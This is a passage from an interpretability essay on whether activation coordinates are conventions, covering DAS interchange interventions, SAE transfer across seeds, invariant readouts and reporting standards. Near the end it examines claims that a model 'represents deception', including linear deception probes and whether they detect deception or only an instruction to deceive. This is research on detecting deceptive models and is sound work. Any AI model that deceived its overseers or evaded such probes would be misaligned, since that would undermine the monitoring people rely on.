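The layer's output is the same for both prompts, so it gives later layers no information about which city the prompt concerns. Yet copying n₁ from A to B pushes the answer toward Paris, and copying it from B to A pushes the answer away. Someone who saw only these two swaps would report that the layer provides the information about which city to name.

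In Makelov and colleagues' terms, the difference n₁ − n₂ is disconnected, because it varies between the prompts but has no effect. The sum n₁ + n₂ is dormant, because it stays the same across the prompts, although changing it would have an effect. The axis of n₁ is an equal mixture of the two, so a swap along it changes the sum by an amount that depends on how the difference varies between the prompts.

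One could object that n₁ is not illusory, since it is a real neuron whose activation differs between the prompts and which writes w. On this description, the layer contains two neurons that respond to the city and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They reply that such a direction is likely to exist in every MLP layer between two components that exchange a feature, and that it is implausible that all those layers contain a pair of real signals that cancel.

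Which description is better depends on the basis, and here the architecture favours the neurons, so the objection is a good one for n₁ in the example. It is weaker for the directions DAS usually finds, which mix many neurons and which the architecture does not favour. In both cases, the swap correctly shows what would happen if the direction changed, but it does not show that the model normally uses that direction to carry the information.

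One check is to copy the whole hidden layer, as in the last row of the table. This changes nothing, so the layer does not pass the difference on. Another check is to remove the part of a direction that the next matrix ignores and repeat the swap. For n₁ this leaves the direction (1, 1), along which the two prompts have the same value, so the effect disappears.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in a language model whose task was to choose which of two names completes a sentence. DAS identified a direction in an MLP's hidden layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. Hidden layers are especially prone to it because they are wide. If the layer is four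 times as wide as the stream, the matrix that maps it back to the stream discards at least three quarters of its dimensions.

### If the map need not be a rotation

Geiger and colleagues note that DAS could use any trainable invertible map instead of a rotation, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines the method with a general invertible function in place of R. Using a general function would drop the assumption that variables lie in flat subspaces, which seems like an improvement, since some concepts may not lie in such subspaces.

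The trouble is that an unrestricted map can do the network's work for it. Take the task with pairs of objects and look at the input itself, before the network has computed anything. Use this map on each pair:

| Pair in the input | After the map: (equal?, first object) |
|---|---|
| A, A | (yes, A) |
| B, B | (yes, B) |
| A, B | (no, A) |
| B, A | (no, B) |

The map is invertible, so it loses no information. Suppose the base pair is (A, A) and the source pair is unequal. Copying the first entry turns (yes, A) into (no, A), which the inverse map turns into the pair (A, B). The network then processes an unequal pair and gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Every swap works, so the accuracy is 100%. By this test the input layer already "represents" equality, although the comparison happened entirely in the analyst's map.

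The same trick works for many other algorithms, provided the layer still distinguishes the inputs and the map can be as complicated as necessary. The trick fails here with a rotation, because equality is not a linear function of the two objects. A high score is therefore evidence only because the map is restricted to rotations. That restriction is also an assumption about how the network stores variables, and the score cannot confirm it.

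### Carrying a dictionary to another training run

If the residual stream's basis is a convention, nothing makes two separately trained copies of a model use the same one. An SAE trained on one copy should then fail on the other until someone aligns their bases. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a single-author preprint, on a toy transformer that checks brackets and on nine versions of Pythia-70M trained with different random seeds.

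McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. The Pythia SAEs were applied to the residual stream of a model trained from a different seed. Their average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the site, and was below zero at all the deeper internal sites. McCann then ran both models on the same text and fitted the orthogonal matrix R that brought the second model's activations closest to the first's. This correction raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

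The failure without R is clear, and it matters in practice because it also occurred between an early and a late checkpoint of a single training run, where the score was −0.86 before the rotation and 0.73 after it. The recovery with R is weaker evidence that the two models have the same features, because in the toy model the SAE could also reconstruct random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, scoring 0.94 to 0.98. The rotated activations scored only slightly higher, at 0.976 to 0.990.

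A more demanding test is whether the same latents are active on the same tokens. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a latent's values on the two seeds rose from less than 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation. So R accounts for part of the difference between seeds, but much of it remains.

McCann also makes a stronger claim, that R is a uniformly random rotation. The first piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. For any orthogonal matrix,

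$$\|R - I\|^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}\,R$$

where tr R, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. A random rotation in 512 dimensions has a trace near zero, so the distance should be close to √1024 = 32. McCann found an average of 31.99, with most values between 31.94 and 32.03.

Any orthogonal matrix with a trace near zero passes this test. If a matrix only reorders the coordinates, its trace is the number of coordinates that stay in place. For a random reordering, that number is one on average, which gives a distance of √1022, or 31.97. So two models with the same axes in a different order could produce McCann's result.

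The second piece of evidence is the eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles through which it turns different planes. McCann found them spread around the circle as they would be for random rotations. This is a better test, since it would detect a matrix that turned everything by a few preferred angles. But a reordering that moves all 512 coordinates in one long cycle would also pass, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. Eigenvalues are the same whatever basis R is written in, so they cannot show whether R lines up with the stored axes. The distance test has the same limitation because it depends on the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues.

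McCann's third test does depend on the axes. The distance from R to the closest reordering was 29.6, only 7% less than the distance to the identity. McCann attributes this reduction to picking the best match for a random matrix. The result rules out R being mainly a reordering, but a few coordinates could still be aligned because the distance is a total over all 512. If R carried five axes exactly onto five others, the distance would drop only to about 29.5.

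The earlier findings about Adam require only that a few coordinates be privileged. Suppose one seed has its outlier at coordinate 17 and another has it at coordinate 40. A rotation R that fits well would have to map one axis almost exactly onto the other, which a uniformly random rotation would practically never do, but the rest of R could still look random. McCann's results are therefore compatible with a basis that is privileged for a handful of outliers, although the claim that R is uniformly random, taken literally, is not. Checking the largest entries of R would help decide between these two descriptions.

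Another of McCann's numbers is hard to reconcile with the claim. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different Pythia seeds matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the features were the same up to a random rotation, the best matches among a few thousand directions in 512 dimensions should have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders match and only the encoders read from a rotated basis. But a decoder's output has to be in the same basis as the activations it reconstructs, so the decoder should have rotated too. One possible cause of the high cosines is that the SAEs started from the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose suspect the same cause in an earlier study that matched SAEs across layers, because all the SAEs in that collection had the same seed.

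### What remains for the researcher to choose

With a learned basis, the objective no longer depends on the stored axes, but it still depends on scale. Tripling one coordinate of the data makes errors along it count nine times as much in an SAE's loss. In DAS, the same stretch changes which subspaces are perpendicular, and so which ones a rotation can separate.

| Choice | With an SAE | With DAS |
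|---|---|---|
| Orientation of the axes | The training finds it | The training finds it |
| Hook point | The researcher | The researcher |
| Scale of each coordinate | The researcher | The researcher |
| Number of directions | Dictionary size and sparsity setting | Size of the subspace, unless learned |
| Form a concept can take | Depends on the encoder | A flat subspace |
| Standard of success | Sparse, accurate reconstruction | Agreement with a proposed algorithm |
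| Data | A sample of text | Pairs of inputs |

Some of these replacements are improvements. Researchers can criticize a proposed algorithm in a way they can't criticize a software default, and they can vary the dictionary size and report what changes. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that SAE features may not be unique even if every one of them is interpretable. They point to mathematical results showing that no method can recover the underlying variables from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

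Joshi and colleagues supply such assumptions by training an SAE on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under the method's conditions, the SAE provably recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, however, it cannot separate them, so the directions it finds depend on which texts the researcher chose to pair.

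## Are raw activations already an interpretation?

Someone who calls raw activations "already interpreted" could be making any of these claims:

- The coordinates of an activation are a convention.
- Every readout that is not invariant carries an assumption about the network.
- No record of a network is free of theory.

The claim about coordinates is true only at some hook points. The claim about readouts is true whenever a researcher treats the readout as a fact about how the network works. The claim about theory is true of every record, but it implies much less than one might expect.

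### Coordinates as a convention

The argument for the claim about coordinates is as follows:

1. A function-preserving change of basis leaves the model's output the same for every input.
2. The same change alters the coordinates of the activation.
3. If two descriptions of a model differ only in ways that affect no output, the choice between them is a convention.
4. So wherever such a change of basis exists, the coordinates are a convention.

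The axes of the residual stream are a convention, like the Greenwich meridian, which geographers chose as the starting line for longitude. A neuron's axis is less arbitrary because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. It is more like the equator, which the Earth's rotation fixes.

The third step is open to challenge because it treats the outputs as all that matters about a model. A rotated copy gives the same outputs in exact arithmetic, but rounding its weights to 4 bits can reduce its accuracy by a different amount. Someone studying rounding errors should therefore treat the stored axes as real, but this reason doesn't apply to someone studying how the model recognizes French, since the rotated copy recognizes it by the same steps.

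### Which statements survive a change of scale

Measurement theorists faced a similar problem with numbers. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how they can be changed without losing what they measure. Celsius is an interval scale because its unit and zero point are both conventional, while length is a ratio scale because only its unit is conventional. In 1963 the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes turned this into a test, under which a numerical statement is meaningful only if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true.

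Suppose the temperature on three days is 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, which is 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit.

| Statement | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 was warmer than day 1 | 20 > 10 | 68 > 50 | Yes |
| The two daily rises were equal | 10 and 10 | 18 and 18 | Yes |
| Day 2 was twice as warm as day 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1.36 | No |

"The second coordinate is seven times the first" fails the same test in a residual stream, since a rotation changes the ratio. This leads to the argument about readouts:

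1. A readout that is not invariant has different values in two models that compute the same function by the same steps.
2. A researcher takes its value as a fact about how the network does its task.
3. The different values cannot both be such facts unless something besides the function makes one basis the right one to read.
4. The researcher is therefore assuming that something does.

The argument does not apply to someone who only reports that the stored value of coordinate 17 is 4.2, without treating it as a fact about how the network does its task. It also does not show that the assumption is false. Physicists can meaningfully say that one gas is twice as hot as another if they use kelvins, because absolute zero is a fact about heat and not a choice. Similarly, the architecture gives researchers a reason to read neurons one by one, and training can provide a reason to do the same for the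 coordinates of a residual stream, as in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. A readout that depends on the basis therefore needs a justification, and there may well be one.

### Theory in the record itself

The physicist Pierre Duhem made the classic case that observation involves theory in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A visitor to a laboratory sees an iron bar swinging and a spot of light moving along a scale. The physicist watching the same spot reports that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. He can say this only because he accepts theories that connect the spot to the current, which the visitor could not learn by looking more closely.

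Hanson extended the point to seeing with the naked eye. He asked whether Tycho Brahe, who believed the Sun circles the Earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believed the Earth moves, see the same thing at dawn. In his account, Brahe sees the Sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it.

Applied to networks, the argument is short:

1. A list of numbers is evidence about a network only together with a description of what the numbers measure.
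2. That description uses terms such as "layer", "token" and "residual stream", which belong to an account of how the network works.
3. So every record that serves as evidence depends on some theory.

This is correct, but the theory is unusually secure. Engineers wrote the architecture, and anyone with the code can check what happens at a hook point. Duhem's physicist could not inspect the laws of electromagnetism in this way. The theory also leaves most questions open. For example, knowing that (3, 4) is the residual stream after block 5 does not help us decide whether it represents French or a falsehood.

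Dependence on theory becomes a problem when a record relies on the theory it is supposed to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an SAE. Anyone who uses one is assuming that features are sparse and linear, even if it was trained without labels. Its sparse latents are then poor evidence that the model's features are sparse, because training would have pushed the latents to be sparse either way. The stored activations do not have this problem.

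### Lossless conversion and stored numbers

One objection to the claim about readouts is that changing coordinates loses no information. Anyone who knows the rotation can turn (5, 0) back into (3, 4), so choosing one list over the other seems to require no assumptions.

The vector is the same in either basis, but a statement about its coordinates may not be true in both. "This token uses only the first dimension" is true of (5, 0) and false of (3, 4). The statement can be converted to "this activation lies entirely along the direction (0.6, 0.8)", which is true in both bases if the direction is rotated too. But this says little by itself, because every vector lies along some direction. The researcher has to explain why this direction matters, which the phrase "first dimension" made easy to overlook. Some conversions also lose information. Normalization, for example, discards the vector's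 length.

Another objection is that the machine actually stores these numbers. A mathematician could have stored others, but the memory holds 3 and 4, so reading them seems to add nothing.

The stored numbers are facts about the file and the hardware. They also affect rounding and, with an optimizer such as Adam, further training. But they are not necessarily facts about the computation. Prices in a spreadsheet are a hundred times larger if they are stored in cents instead of euros, but the shop charges the same amount. To conclude from a large value at coordinate 17 that the model is strongly representing something, a researcher needs evidence that later layers treat coordinate 17 differently from other directions.

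### Whether interventions settle the matter

Another reply is to change the coordinates' values instead of arguing about what they mean. If setting a coordinate to zero changes the model's answer, it seems that the coordinate must matter, whether or not the choice of basis is a convention.

However, "set the first coordinate to zero" describes different interventions in different bases. In the rotation argument's one-neuron toy model, the stream was (3, 4) in the original and (5, 0) in the rotated copy. Both versions gave token A a score of 7 and token B a score of 2.

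| Intervention | Stream after it | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first coordinate set to zero | (0, 4) | 4 | 8 |
| Rotated model, first coordinate set to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated model, same direction removed as in the original | (3.2, 2.4) | 4 | 8 |

In the original, the intervention makes B the top token. In the rotated copy, the intervention with the same name produces a tie. The last row matches the original result because the experimenter rotated the intervention along with the model. The outcome of an intervention is therefore a fact about the network once someone has fully specified the change as a vector at a hook point. The basis matters when the experimenter chooses which change to make.

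Interventions also support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them. Joshi and colleagues use refusal, where a model declines a request, as an example. If researchers can predict refusal from a layer's activations, they have shown that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have shown that this intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result identifies the refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might produce the same effect. Makelov and colleagues' misleading swaps also changed the output without revealing how the model normally works.

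### Do invariant readouts give a neutral base?

The most promising way to avoid these problems is to use only invariant readouts, an approach with a philosophical tradition behind it. In *Symmetry* (1952), Hermann Weyl identified objectivity with invariance under a group of transformations. Robert Nozick developed the idea in *Invariances* (2001), arguing that a fact is more objective the more transformations leave it unchanged. For example, Brahe and Kepler could both have agreed that the angle between the Sun and the horizon was growing, because the angle is the same whichever of the two is moving.

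On this view, the product of an activation with a reader is more objective than the cosine between two activations, and the cosine is more objective than a single residual coordinate. But this ranking depends on which transformations are permitted, and someone has to choose what they must preserve. If they must preserve only the outputs, every rotation of the residual stream is permitted. If they must also preserve how the model would respond to further training with Adam, a general rotation is not permitted, because Adam would take a different step in the rotated copy. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs would still be allowed. A coordinate that is a matter of convention in a finished model may therefore be objective, up to its index and sign, in a model about to be fine-tuned.

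Even if researchers agree on which transformations a measurement should be invariant to, that doesn't determine what to measure. In a residual stream, one could record the dot products between all pairs of activations in a dataset. Rotating the activations leaves these products unchanged, and together they determine the activations up to a rotation or reflection. This is about as neutral as a record can be at a given hook point on a given set of texts. But a million tokens give about 500 billion distinct dot products, so anyone reading them has to select some.

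Different choices about what to measure can also give conflicting answers. For example, two pairs of final activations can be equally far apart in Euclidean distance but differ in the KL divergence between the predictions they produce. Both measures are invariant under rotation, so a researcher cannot use invariance to decide which pair is more similar, and has to choose whether similarity means closeness in the residual stream or similar predictions.

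Joshi and colleagues illustrate the effect of selection with two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Similarly, invariant readouts can all be correct and still miss the structure that matters, because nobody ran the test that would reveal it.

Choosing which readouts to take therefore depends on theory. A doctor also relies on theory when taking a patient's temperature instead of their blood pressure, but the temperature is no less objective. Selection determines what gets measured, whereas the choice of basis changes the value a researcher gets when reading a single residual coordinate. Selection becomes misleading when someone treats the chosen readouts as complete, or tries many and reports only the one that worked.

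### Interpretability defined by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, make invariance the basis of a definition. They propose that a model is interpretable for a given user if it has four symmetries:

- **Inference equivariance:** the user can translate the input into their own terms, predict the result with a mental model, and get the same answer as by running the model and translating its output.
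- **Information invariance:** the model can compress its input into far fewer variables without losing anything relevant to the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** a translation between the model's terms and the user's keeps each term attached to the same objects, as "black" and "noir" are.
- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about, such as linear ones.

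All of these except information invariance refer to a user. In one of their examples, a model detects whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The model is not interpretable to a student who can reason only about weighted sums, because the student has no mental model that matches it, but it is interpretable to a researcher who can also reason about a function with one bend.

None of the four symmetries is a change of basis inside the network. Information invariance leaves the basis open, because any invertible recoding of the compressed variables keeps the same information. In this account, the user's concepts narrow down the coordinates, so reading activations still depends on assumptions, which are explicitly the user's.

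Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal leaves unclear how violating a symmetry would lead to a concrete failure of an existing interpretability method. They also warn of a streetlight effect, where researchers who favour symmetries that humans can interpret may overlook structure that doesn't fit human concepts but still affects what the model does.

In a later paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) partly answer the objection about concrete failures. They reduce the list to three symmetries and give each a formula that measures violations. One symmetry requires a concept score to rise whenever the user would say that the concept has increased. They tested this requirement by showing models pairs of images and asking which was redder. For two of the three models, the answer could depend on which image came first, which would affect anyone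 who used those models to label data.

The authors do not specify how much the concept score rises, because they consider the size of the change an arbitrary convention. Their concept scores are ordinal in Stevens's terms, so it is meaningful to call one thing rounder than another, but not twice as round.

Another of their formulas measures how much the output depends on anything besides the chosen concepts, where 0 means not at all. It compares directions of sensitivity, so the score also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Suppose a concept responds only to the first coordinate of a representation, while the output responds equally to both, giving a score of 0.5. If an engineer triples the second coordinate and adjusts the weights to compensate, the output becomes a third as sensitive to that coordinate and the score drops to 0.1, even though the model still computes the same function.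 A score of exactly 0 stays 0 under any invertible map, but intermediate scores are comparable only if the coordinate scales are comparable.

The worry about the streetlight effect remains, and one of their experiments supports it. They trained small language models to predict text through 623 named concepts. The version that could use only these concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a path for information outside the concepts closed most of the gap. Much of the information the model needed was therefore outside the readable vocabulary. A larger vocabulary might reduce the gap, but someone who studied only the 623 concepts would have missed that information.

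### The units of an explanation

Choosing a basis is part of the wider question of which parts an explanation should refer to. Sharkey and colleagues say that decomposition aims to carve networks at their joints. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that this assumes there is a single correct way to divide a network. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

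This is convincing for levels of description, but it doesn't make every basis equally good. A description in terms of organs leaves out detail that a description in terms of cells includes, so a biologist can learn from each. Two lists of coordinates that differ only by a rotation contain the same information, so having both adds nothing. Preferring one requires a different kind of reason, such as a nonlinearity that acts on its axes.

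Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic that there is something definite to find. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and they call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts closely match the model's at every layer. Taken literally, this standard depends on the basis. An explanation that predicts (5, 0) where the model has (3, 4) looks wrong, although it may describe a rotated copy of the network that works identically. Judging how closely activations match also requires a distance measure, which a single outlier coordinate can dominate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that precision has no meaning without a metric. One could repair the definition for the residual stream by allowing a single rotation, the same at every layer, before comparing activations.

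Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal thing that carries information, from its content, what the information is about. A neuron or a direction in the stream is a vehicle, and "the text is in French" is content. The choice of basis matters mainly for claims about vehicles. Two researchers could agree that a model represents the language of a text but disagree about whether one neuron or a mixture of many carries that information.

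### "This model represents deception at layer L"

A sentence like this combines several claims. The table lists them separately for a linear probe on the residual stream, under the assumption that all changes of basis are rotations.

| Assertion | Depends on the basis or scale? | Depends on the hook point? | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe separates deceptive from honest answers | No, if the fitting method favours no coordinates | Yes | Texts, labels, token position |
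| One coordinate stands for deception | Yes | Yes | Texts, labels, token position |
| This answer has a deception score of 3 | Yes, on the scale | Yes | How the researcher scaled the probe |
| Layer L, rather than another layer, represents it | No | Yes | Which other layers the researcher tried |
| The model uses this information | No, if the edit rotates with the stream | Yes | What the edit puts in place of the old value |
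| The content is deception, not something that accompanies it | No | Partly | Control texts and the definition of deception |

The first assertion is the most secure, because if it is true of a model, it is true of every rotated copy. But it is much weaker than the original sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the model misrepresent the property. A successful probe satisfies only the first condition. To establish the other two, a researcher would have to show that removing the information lowers performance on a task that needs it, and that inserting it into an honest case makes the model treat that case as deceptive.

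The last assertion has little to do with coordinates. Kumar's probes may have detected the instruction to deceive instead of deception itself, and no rotation or change of scale would have revealed that. Williams and colleagues also ask whether current models have the mental states that lying requires. The answer depends partly on how one defines lying, which is a philosophical question as well as an experimental one.

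Joshi and colleagues ask whether someone who finds a "deception feature" has discovered something the model represents or has built a useful fiction for predicting and steering it. Either can be valuable, but they need different evidence. They compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. Whether a claim is overstated depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes", so this figure is not an error rate.

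### What to report and what to repeat

Because so much depends on these choices, a researcher should state them precisely enough for someone else to obtain the same numbers:

- **Hook point:** the block, the place within it, whether it comes before or after normalization, and the token position. A software library's name for it can be ambiguous.
- **Basis:** the stored coordinates, principal components, a learned rotation or a dictionary, along with the data and settings used to find it.
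- **Scale:** whether the software folded the gains or centred the weights, and any rescaling the researcher applied afterwards.

How much the basis matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs coordinates only up to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift), because such a map preserves whether a flat boundary can separate two groups. Steering needs the right subspace, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual elements. A researcher who reports only a probe's accuracy therefore has less need to justify the basis than one who assigns a meaning to a single coordinate.

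Repeating the analysis in a random basis tests whether the stored axes matter to a result:

1. Draw a random orthogonal matrix and multiply every recorded activation by it, using the same matrix for all tokens.
2. Run the whole analysis again with the same settings, including any training of probes or dictionaries.
3. Repeat with new random matrices and compare the results with those for the stored basis.

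If a readout such as a probe's accuracy should not depend on the choice of coordinates, the results in different coordinates should agree, apart from the usual variation between training runs. If they don't, some step of the analysis depends on the coordinates. Likely causes are standardization, a penalty that favours probes with few nonzero weights, or an optimizer such as Adam.

If the readout concerns single coordinates, such as how many match a human concept, the random bases provide a baseline, as they did for Zhou and colleagues. With 19 random bases, an arbitrary stored basis would score highest only about one time in 20. A stored basis that scores higher than all 19 is therefore probably special in some way, but its coordinates are not necessarily more meaningful, because a few outliers could also raise its score if the score is sensitive to large values.

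The random-basis test also can't detect a method that finds meaning everywhere. Joshi and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic descriptions of SAE latents scored well even on transformers with random weights. An SAE's loss doesn't favour the stored axes, so its latents could look equally meaningful before and after a rotation. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network checks whether the method finds meaning there too.

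The remaining test is to repeat the analysis at nearby sites, such as the blocks before and after, the other side of a normalization, and the separate outputs of the attention layer and the MLP. Probes and dictionaries must be retrained at each site. If ten neighbouring layers score within the margin of error of one another, the researcher should report all ten instead of only the best.

For the deception claim, a researcher might then write: "A linear probe on the residual stream after blocks 20 to 34, at the last token of the answer, separates answers written under an instruction to deceive from honest ones. We used the weights as distributed and did not rescale the activations. Accuracy was the same in 19 random bases." This is longer than "the model represents deception at layer 27", but another researcher could check every part of it.
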